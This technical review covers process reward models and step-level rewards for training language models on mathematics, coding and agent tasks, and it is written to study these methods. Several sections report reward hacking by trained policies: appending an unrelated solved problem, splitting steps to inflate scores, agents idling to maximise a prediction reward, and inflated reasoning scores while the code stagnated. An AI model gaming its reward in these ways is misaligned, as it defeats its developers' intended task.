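In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels for steps in AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Reward models trained on step labels clearly outperformed those trained on final outcomes, but step labels are expensive. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first error in AI-written solutions. Up to five experts checked each solution, but the researchers still had to discard about 30% of the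 solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed.

### Counting successful continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with sampling. They cut off a solution after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it several times. The soft label for that step is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The correct answers come from the dataset, so no AI judge is involved.

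Suppose a four-step solution ends in a wrong answer, and the completer writes eight continuations from each point:

| Solution so far | Correct continuations | Soft label | Change | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | | |
| After step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | −0.13 | 1 |
| After step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | −0.50 | 1 |
| After step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0 |

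The changes add up to −0.5, which is the final result minus the initial chance of success. They therefore divide one failure among four steps, with step 3 accounting for most of it.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate, though. After step 1, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} = 0.15,$$

and the 95% interval for the true chance of success runs from 35% to 97%. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 continuations. The changes are noisier still, because each is the difference between two estimates. If the true chance were 0.75 both before and after a step, the measured change would have a standard error of 0.22, so the small drop at step 2 means nothing.

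The hard labels place the first error at step 4, because one lucky continuation was enough to mark step 3 as correct. More sampling makes this worse. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels matched theirs on 86% of steps. As the number of continuations rose, that agreement fell, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

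The labels were still good enough to help select answers. A reward model trained on the hard labels picked a correct solution for 44.5% of 500 competition problems, choosing from 256 solutions to each. The figure was 40.4% for a reward model trained on final outcomes and 39.4% for a majority vote.

### Valid steps and promising steps

A person who checks a step asks whether it is valid. Sampled continuations instead estimate the chance of success from that point,

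$$Q_\pi(x_{1:t}) = P_\pi(\text{correct final answer} \mid x_{1:t}),$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the problem with the first $t$ steps and $\pi$ is the completer.

Suppose a solution simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes. The step is invalid but gives the correct value, 1/4. Nearly every continuation will then reach the right answer, so the step's soft label will be close to 1. Conversely, a valid first step on a very hard problem can get a label of 0 because the completer can't do the rest. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a wrong step can even help by ruling out an approach.

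A step's validity also becomes hard to define after the first error. In one ProcessBench example, the task is to find $n$ between 0 and 180 such that $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then wrongly assumes that $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$ and arrives at $\cos(-28°)$. The next step rewrites this as $\cos 28°$, which is valid algebra but doesn't lead to the correct answer, 152. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked their experts to mark only the first error.

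Correct answers with wrong steps are common on hard problems. The experts checked solutions by twelve open models, the newest from 2024:

| Problem set | Solutions with a correct answer | Share containing a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 51.8% |

### The Qwen team's comparison

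In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much this matters for training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources, then tested whether each version could find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, using the experts' labels as ground truth. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. They also had each version pick the best of eight solutions and scored its pick only on the final answer.

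| Source of step labels | Training examples | F1 for finding errors | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors and worst for picking answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. But we would expect a reversal if sampled continuations teach a model to predict success. A reward model that rejects a correct answer because of a wrong step loses a point in the best-of-8 test, even though it judged the steps correctly.

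The difference shows more directly in ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the correct answer. The model located the error in only 3.8% of these solutions when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the public Math-Shepherd data, compared with 38.2% when they trained it on PRM800K.

They improved the sampled labels by keeping a solution only if the AI judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the solutions, and training on them worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered in this way, their final 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5. They also found that a step should count as wrong only if all eight continuations fail. Requiring more than one continuation to succeed made the reward model worse on both tests, probably because it marked many valid steps on hard problems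 as wrong.

The two kinds of step score also need to be combined differently to give one score for a whole solution. If three steps each have an independent 80% chance of being valid, the chance that all three are valid is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. But if each score is the chance of eventual success, and it is 80% after every step, the solution's chance of success is still 80%. In the Qwen team's tests, the last step's score worked best for models trained on sampled continuations, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for those trained on labels from people or the AI judge.

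Human-style step labels remain valuable in more recent work. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with a new method detected errors better than one given ordinary supervised training in the same setup. But the Qwen team's model, which had much more step supervision, did best overall, and a reward model trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly.

### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

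Sampling continuations is expensive. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, each solution needs 80 continuations. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that collecting labels this way takes about 39 times as much computation as training a reward model on final outcomes. Their alternative is to train only on outcomes but define the reward as a log-ratio between two language models:

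$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that $\sigma(r(y))$ predicts whether solution $y$ is correct. (Here $\beta$ only scales the reward and is not the optimisation pressure.) A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the reward is a sum:

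$$r(y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Each term is the reward for one token, and a step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For example, if $\pi_\theta$ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it 0.3, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the token's reward is $0.05 \log 2 \approx 0.035$.

To see what these rewards mean, let $q_t$ be their sum up to token $t$, and average $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution:

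$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right] = e^{q_t/\beta} \sum_{\text{endings}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{ending} \mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{ending} \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{ending} \mid y_{\le t})} = e^{q_t/\beta}.$$

The reference probabilities cancel, and the remaining probabilities sum to one. So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the possible final rewards, and computing it doesn't require sampling any continuations. Yuan and colleagues prove that it lies between the plain average, which corresponds to soft labels, and the maximum, which corresponds to hard labels. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value they used, it is close to the maximum. If half of the possible endings have a reward of 0 and half have −1, the plain average is −0.5 but $q_t$ is −0.035. If only a tenth have a reward of 0 and the rest have −1, $q_t$ is still −0.115.

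The identity holds for any $\pi_\theta$, even an untrained one, because it describes the reward model's own outputs and not the true outcomes. If the reward model overrates a type of solution, its step scores for that type will also be too high.

The scores also can't serve as probabilities of success for the reference model's solutions. Over those solutions, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages exactly 1. If half of them are correct, the ratio averages at most 2 over the correct ones, so at $\beta = 0.05$ their average predicted probability $\sigma(r)$ is at most 0.51. A calibrated model that distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones would give the correct ones a much higher average. The scores can still rank solutions, because wrong ones can score far lower.

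In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, this method picked correct answers more often than their version of Math-Shepherd, with less than 1/38 of the training data. But that test counts only final answers. On ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of about 31 for two reward models of this type, lower than for any of the three label sources they compared.

The main advantage is that the reward model is easy to keep up to date. PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, updates it while a policy trains. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers or runs unit tests. The reward model scores every token and then trains on the outcomes of those checks, so it needs no step labels for the policy's latest solutions.

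Later papers describe limits. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that token-level rewards of this kind fit the training distribution but often generalise poorly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) learns the value of each partial solution to try to make these rewards more faithful. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the sum is exact only if each action fully determines what comes next. This holds when a model writes text, but a website may respond unpredictably to an agent's click, which leaves extra terms in the formula that don't cancel.

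### Many steps but few outcomes

Forty step labels from one attempt contain much less information than forty labels from separate attempts. Suppose a developer has $n$ attempts of $T$ steps each, and the labels within an attempt have a correlation of $\rho$. For estimating an average, they are worth about

$$\frac{nT}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With 200 attempts of forty steps, there are 8,000 labels. If every step simply inherits the attempt's final outcome, $\rho$ is 1 and they are worth 200. They are worth about 390 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1,630 at $\rho = 0.1$.

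DeepMind ran into this problem with its Go program, AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a value network to predict the winner from a board position, at first using every position from complete games between people. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set.

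The AlphaGo team then had the program play itself and built a new dataset from one position in each of 30 million games. The error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. Test errors on the old and new datasets aren't strictly comparable, because the old dataset came from human games and the new one from self-play, but the gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

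That fix is practical when a program can play millions of games against itself. A developer with 200 graded attempts can keep all the steps, but should treat the sample size as 200 when judging the risk of overfitting. Sampling continuations from each step helps somewhat because it gives each step new outcomes, but neighbouring steps still come from the same problem and share most of their text.

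### How far step scores overstate success

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether step scores are calibrated as probabilities of success. The researchers had six language models write eight solutions to each problem, and then eight continuations from every step. They estimated the true probability of success at each step as the share of its continuations that were correct. They compared these estimates with the scores of the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter reward model on 500 MATH problems and 60 harder ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

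Their correction retrains a small part of the reward model so that it predicts quantiles of the success probability $p$ instead of a single score. For the quantile at level $b$, a prediction $\hat r$ has the loss

$$b\,\max(0,\, p - \hat r) + (1-b)\,\max(0,\, \hat r - p).$$

At $b = 0.1$, the loss penalizes overestimating nine times as heavily as underestimating by the same amount, so the best prediction is the 10th percentile of the true probability. The training data came from 500 other MATH problems. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the original scores and of the corrected median.

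| Solver | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the original error on AIME was overestimation. Park and colleagues say that overestimation is worse for weaker solvers and harder problems. On MATH, the weakest solver has the largest error. But on AIME, R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most problems, has the largest error, and Llama-3.2-1B, which solved almost none, has the smallest, possibly because the weakest solver's mistakes are easier to spot.

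Part of the overestimation comes from comparing a step's validity with the solver's chance of success. The Qwen team built this reward model to judge validity, so a valid step towards an AIME solution deserves a high score even if the solver will probably fail.

The corrected AIME results also look better than they are. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of these problems, so always predicting failure would give an ECE near zero. After correction, most AIME steps have low scores, so those scores dominate the ECE. When every score range is weighted equally, the error after correction is still between 0.13 and 0.40. The corrected model's rare high scores therefore remain unreliable, and training would favor the steps that receive them.

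Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a binning method reduced the error less than retraining did, especially on AIME. These methods give all steps with the same original score the same calibrated score, while the retrained model's score can also depend on the problem and how far the solution has progressed.

Correct probabilities are useful even when the ranking stays the same, for example in deciding how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

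$$N = \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. That is 7 attempts for $p = 0.5$ and 44 for $p = 0.1$. If the score is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.1, seven attempts have only a 52% chance of including a success.

In the experiment, the original scores were so high that this rule allowed about one attempt per problem. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 47.6% when the reward model always chose from 64 attempts. With the corrected 10% quantile, it solved 46.2% using 64% as many attempts.

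### Step scores depend on who finishes the solution

The probability of success from a given step depends on the solver that continues from it. In a single attempt, Llama-3.2-1B solves 23% of the MATH problems and Qwen-2.5-7B solves 80%. Even before the first step, calibrated scores would therefore have to average 0.23 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. A reward model can't produce both averages if its only inputs are the problem and the steps. Park and colleagues correct the scores for a particular solver, which requires new continuations for each solver.

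The choice of completer also affects sampled labels. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to human ones, and that a completer did much worse if its training data did not include the problems it had to finish.

A reward model can lose its advantage over majority voting after the solver is trained on its scores. Before training on Math-Shepherd's scores, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems when the reward model chose among its solutions, and 35.1% by majority vote. After training, it solved 41.1% with the reward model and 42.3% by majority vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger solver.

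A developer who wants current success probabilities has to sample again as the policy improves, which takes 320 continuations for each forty-step attempt. Human labels of whether a step is valid stay correct when the policy changes, because validity doesn't depend on which model continues from the step. But a reward model trained on those labels can still score a new policy's steps wrongly. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels worked better than PRM800K for selecting answers on MATH. They attribute this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to differences between the GPT-4 solutions labeled in PRM800K and the solutions of the open models they tested.

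## Training on step rewards alongside the final outcome

A developer can train on outcomes alone when a program can check every final result, but an outcome reward gives every step of an attempt the same credit and provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. Step scores could fill both gaps, but they are often wrong, and training favours the steps that are scored too high. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use step scores to distribute credit within an attempt, while using the true outcome to determine which attempts deserve credit.

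### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of step reward that can't change which policy is best, however wrong the scores are. It starts from a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state $s$ looks, where the state is the task and everything done so far. On top of any true reward, each step earns the change in potential, $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$. (If the learner discounts later rewards, it multiplies the first term by the discount factor.) Over three steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

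$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the developer sets the potential of every finished attempt to zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all attempts at a task. Suppose attempt A succeeds and attempt B fails:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: potential | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | |
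| A: step reward | | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| B: potential | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | |
| B: step reward | | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

With an outcome reward of 1 for success, A earns 0.8 in total and B earns −0.2. A's total is still higher by 1, although B looked better after each of the first two steps.

The step rewards can still speed up learning. Many methods credit a step with all the reward from that step onward, which here equals the outcome minus the potential just before the step. In attempt B, that gives −0.2 for the first step, −0.7 for the second and −0.9 for the third. The third step gets the largest penalty because it failed from the most promising position.

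Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the true reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the environment. Step rewards used in practice often break the condition on finished attempts. The web agents described earlier earned a reward equal to half of each change in their progress score, and the score didn't return to zero at the end. An agent that failed with a score of 0.9 therefore kept 0.35 more reward than one that failed with 0.2.

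### Shaping under group-normalised advantages

Standard GRPO gives each attempt one advantage, based on its total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so correct shaping adds the same constant to each total and doesn't change the advantages.

To benefit from it, the developer has to give each step its own advantage, and that can break the guarantee. Suppose the developer compares individual step rewards instead of sums. B's first step earns more than A's, so training encourages that step. The −0.9 that should cancel this reward counts only against B's last step.

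Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested such a reward, mainly on agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The agent earned 0.1 times the change in that score, so an episode's step rewards could add up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. Even so, all eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the collapsed agents predicted perfectly, used up all 50 steps and completed no tasks.

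This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ mainly in their small step rewards. As shown earlier, multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so lowering the coefficient of 0.1 doesn't reduce the step reward's influence in such a group. The same is true of Wang's software, which normalised over individual steps. Runs with coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The next table compares single runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, with results averaged over each run's last six checks.

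| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, usual normalisation | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, usual normalisation | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, dropping groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still added nothing.

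This reward also breaks the 1999 proof's assumption that the potential depends only on the state. It scored the agent's own predictions, so the agent could raise it by staying where nothing surprising happened. When Wang replaced the scores with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent couldn't influence, success fell to 23.4% but never collapsed to zero. Amplified noise alone therefore lowers success a lot, and a score that the agent can manipulate lowers it further.

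### Rewarding good reasoning only when the program works

A simpler way to keep the outcome in charge is a gate, which pays the proxy reward only for attempts that succeed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied one to programming problems. A program earns 1 if it passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise, and a reward model gives the reasoning before it a score between 0 and 1. (This is one score for the whole reasoning, not one per step.) Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

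$$R = R_{\text{out}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\cdot R_{\text{proc}}.$$

Simply adding the two scores may look safe, since a failing program could never earn more than a working one. But GRPO compares each program with the group's mean, and a failing program can exceed that:

| Unit tests | Reasoning score | Reward if added | Advantage | Reward if gated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
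| Pass | 0.20 | 1.20 | +1.24 | 1.20 | +1.73 |
| Fail | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fail | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fail | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.58 |

Adding the scores encourages the second program because its reasoning reads well. When Fan and colleagues did this without a gate, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the programs stopped improving. With the gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and the programs kept improving.

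The gate helped even though the reward model was weak. The reward model picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 test pairs, and it was trained on reasoning that another AI model had deliberately improved or degraded. A 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4% across the benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on outcomes alone and 58.5% with the gated reward. Nearly half of the gain from 54.9% to 58.5% comes from the easy and medium problems of one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where the percentages correspond to seven more solved problems out of 94. In mathematics the average rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, but most of that gain came from two more correct answers on a 30-problem competition.

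Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also recommends gating on correctness once a policy starts to exploit a reward with several components. In one of the book's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

A gate removes one expected benefit of step rewards, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails and earns zero. If every attempt succeeds, the reasoning score alone decides the advantages, and GRPO magnifies tiny differences in it, as it did with Wang's prediction reward. A gate also needs the true outcome of every attempt. The company couldn't use one for its clinical notes, because a physician would have to read each note before the grader's score could count.

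### PURE and PRIME

PURE, the method in *Stop Summation* (2025), combines step scores with verified outcomes and changes how the step scores add up. Reinforcement learning normally sums them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing imperfect step scores accumulates their errors and lets a model exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. PURE instead values a solution by its worst step:

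| | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Solution with an error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The sum of the step scores favours the solution with the error. Adding five trivial steps that each score 0.9 would raise the sum by 4.5, but it can't raise the minimum. The minimum probably favours shorter solutions, since they have fewer chances of a low score. It also fails when the scorer overrates every step of a wrong solution, which only a verified outcome would reveal.

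PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues described earlier, retrains its scorer on new outcomes as the policy changes. The scorer may need only outcomes, since Yuan and colleagues found that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd didn't improve an outcome-trained scorer of the same type. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME computes advantages by comparing each solution with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It therefore avoids the amplification that ruined Wang's agents.

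PRIME's published 7-billion-parameter model scores about as well as models trained on outcomes alone. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists its average on six mathematics benchmarks as 43.6%, compared with 43.9% for the paper's own outcome-only run. Fan and colleagues list 48.2% against 48.0% on three benchmarks. Neither comparison is controlled, because the models had different training data, and the two papers report different scores for PRIME on the 2024 AIME competition (20.0% and 26.7%, or six and eight problems out of 30). These figures neither show nor rule out a benefit from updating the scorer.

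### How policies exploit step scores

Rahman and colleagues documented three ways a policy can exploit a step scorer that explains in words whether each step is correct and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The scorer, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on labels from another model, Qwen3-32B, which checked each solution 16 times; a majority vote decided the label for each step. The researchers used no true answers to build the scorer, but they did use them to test the policies.

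In the first exploit, the policy solved an unrelated problem and appended it to its answer. The scorer graded the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers prevented this by giving no reward to outputs with more than one answer or any text after the answer.

The second exploit was to inflate the number of steps. One version of the reward was

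$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{verdict},$$

with a verdict of 0 or 1. A wrong solution with three correct steps and two wrong ones earns 0.24. If the policy splits each correct step into six, 18 of 20 steps are correct and the same solution earns 0.36. The policy did learn to break simple operations into many small steps, and this reward performed worst of the four that the researchers compared.

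Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which led to the third exploit. The policy put its whole solution into a single step, so one favourable judgment earned the full step reward.

The simplest reward used only the scorer's final verdict, so the policy gained nothing by manipulating the step count. A policy trained on this reward averaged 47.4% on the six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on true answers. It would be surprising if AI-made labels really worked better than true answers, and the difference on each of the two AIME competitions was a single problem.

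Another version reinforced only the correct steps of above-average solutions and penalised only the wrong steps of below-average ones. It did better still on three of the benchmarks, with 44.0% against 41.1% for the verdict alone. The policy could exploit this version too by inflating its steps, because the scorer then marked few steps of a long solution as wrong.

### Partial credit and abstaining

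A dense reward can also change behaviour that the main test doesn't measure. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They took true theorems, removed one hypothesis from each, and asked the model for an example that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion. A separate program for each statement checked these conditions one by one. An AI model wrote the programs, and a human check of 177 of their decisions found 97.7% correct.

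The dense reward gave up to 0.25 for the share of hypotheses satisfied, 0.65 for violating the conclusion and 0.10 for correct formatting. It deducted 0.30 if the model abstained by answering "NONE". The sparse reward gave 1 for violating the conclusion and nothing for partial success. It was also a proxy, because it gave the 1 even if the example broke a hypothesis. Both rewards deducted 1 for answers that the program couldn't read.

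| | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| False statements disproved | 49% | 46% |
| True theorems recognised as true | 33% | 66% |
| Reward for a readable but wrong example | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | −0.20 | 0 |

The first two rows are averages over four runs. The two policies were about equally good at the task, but the one with the dense reward recognised only half as many true theorems. It had learned that any attempt earns more reward than abstaining, and it abstained on 2% of false test statements, compared with 10% for the other policy.

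Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, but the explicit penalty for abstaining accounts for more of the reward gap, and no experiment tests the two separately. The difference also nearly disappeared when they asked directly whether each theorem was true (71% against 75%). The clinical grader could create the same incentive if it gave partial credit for a plausible follow-up plan and none for writing that the conversation didn't mention one.

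### Iterative Reward Calibration

Developers of tool-using agents often set step rewards by hand. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) propose deriving these rewards from data on which actions accompany success. They trained agents on Tau-Bench, where an agent serves airline customers. AI models play the customers, but the outcome is ground truth because a program checks whether the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

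In the first reward design, a tool call that exactly matched a reference action earned 1, and looking something up earned 0.3. Training a 30-billion-parameter model with these rewards lowered the share of test tasks it completed from 58% to 54%. Training with outcome rewards alone raised it to 68%.

To find out why, they compared successful and failed attempts among 5,952 from training:

| Type of turn | First reward | In successful attempts | In failed attempts | New reward |
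|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference action | 1.0 | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | 54.2% | 45.8% | Unchanged |
| Lookup | 0.3 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.6% | −0.1 |
| Error | −0.1 | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 |

Lookups were equally common in both, so rewarding them did nothing to separate good attempts from bad ones. The general rule gives turn type $c$ a reward of

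$$r_c = \alpha\,\rho_c \;\text{ if } |\rho_c| > \delta, \qquad r_c = 0 \;\text{ otherwise},$$

where $\rho_c$ is the correlation between an attempt containing that type of turn and the attempt succeeding. The developer then checks whether each type's average advantage has the intended sign, and repeats the procedure with new attempts if it doesn't.

A turn's advantage can have the wrong sign because the outcome also contributes to it. In a failed attempt, a lookup's own advantage was about +0.05 and the outcome's was about −0.87, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed. To fix this, Modecrua and colleagues reduced the weight of the outcome's separate advantage to 0.3 and discounted the outcome more heavily for earlier turns.

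The new rewards don't follow the rule. Errors are far more strongly associated with failure than other database changes are, yet both received −0.1. The percentages also seem to measure different things, since three rows add up to about 100% and the other two don't. The correlations pool all tasks, so they can mislead in the same way as pooled measures of a grader. If hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures, errors will correlate with failure even if they don't cause it.

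The rewards account for little of the 14-point gap between 54% and 68%. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of it to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run. They attribute 25% to the dense rewards spreading training over uninformative turns, and 5%, or 0.7 points, to advantages with the wrong sign. The outcome-only run was also shorter, with 60 updates compared with 187 for the other.

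| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards only | Hand-set turn rewards | Recalibrated turn rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 58.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 66.7% |

Recalibration clearly improved on the hand-set rewards, but it beat outcome rewards by only 1.5 and 2.1 points. Each score comes from 200 runs, four on each of 50 tasks. For a success rate of 66.7%, the standard error is at least 3.3 points, and more if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The small model's total gain of 2.9 points, about six runs out of 200, is smaller than the standard error, so it could be noise. Its scores of 63.8% and 66.7% also can't be simple success rates, because neither gives a whole number of successes out of 200.

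The researchers also compared many versions of the rewards and training settings on the same 50 tasks, which favours versions that scored well by chance. One version of the small model scored anywhere from 59.1% to 66.7%, and the paper's headline figure is the top of that range.

### What step rewards cost

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether sampled continuations are worth the tokens they use, in preregistered studies with 1,668 training runs on six small models. Many of those runs tested ways of choosing training problems, and the rest compared step rewards with outcome-only GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers.

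Their main step reward cuts each solution at five points, samples four continuations from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in the success rate. If the cuts divide a solution into six equal parts, the continuations from one set of cuts contain

$$\tfrac{5}{6}+\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{3}{6}+\tfrac{2}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6} = 2.5$$

solutions' worth of text. Four sets contain 10, so continuations make up about 10/11, or 91%, of everything the model writes, which matches the measured share. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates and the step reward allowed 50.

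After the same number of updates, the policy with the step reward was 1.5 points more accurate. The other comparisons all went against it:

| Lead over outcome-only training, in points | Four continuations per cut | One continuation per cut |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | −14.3 | −6.8 |
| Equal training time, stopping when the step-reward run has used its tokens | −7.8 | −2.2 |
| Equal training time, stopping when the outcome-only run has used its tokens | −3.3 | −1.1 |

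The gap is smaller for training time because generating a continuation takes less time than training on it. The last row comes from a separate study that allowed longer solutions, and its −1.1 is not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues preregistered the equal-token comparisons and the last row, but not the 1.5-point lead or the second row.

They also tried replacing the continuations with a low-compute regression that predicts success from the model's internal state. The better of its two versions ended 0.7 points above outcome-only training with the same number of tokens, and 0.7 points below it with the same training time.

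In another experiment, giving the step reward a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with outcome-only training, even with the same number of updates. At checkpoints during these runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Yet the part of the update that outcome rewards couldn't have produced still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the direction that independent samples indicated would raise accuracy. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was also about 30 times as large as with a small weight. Training on a step reward can therefore cause over-optimisation after many updates, even when the reward gives the right direction for the next one.

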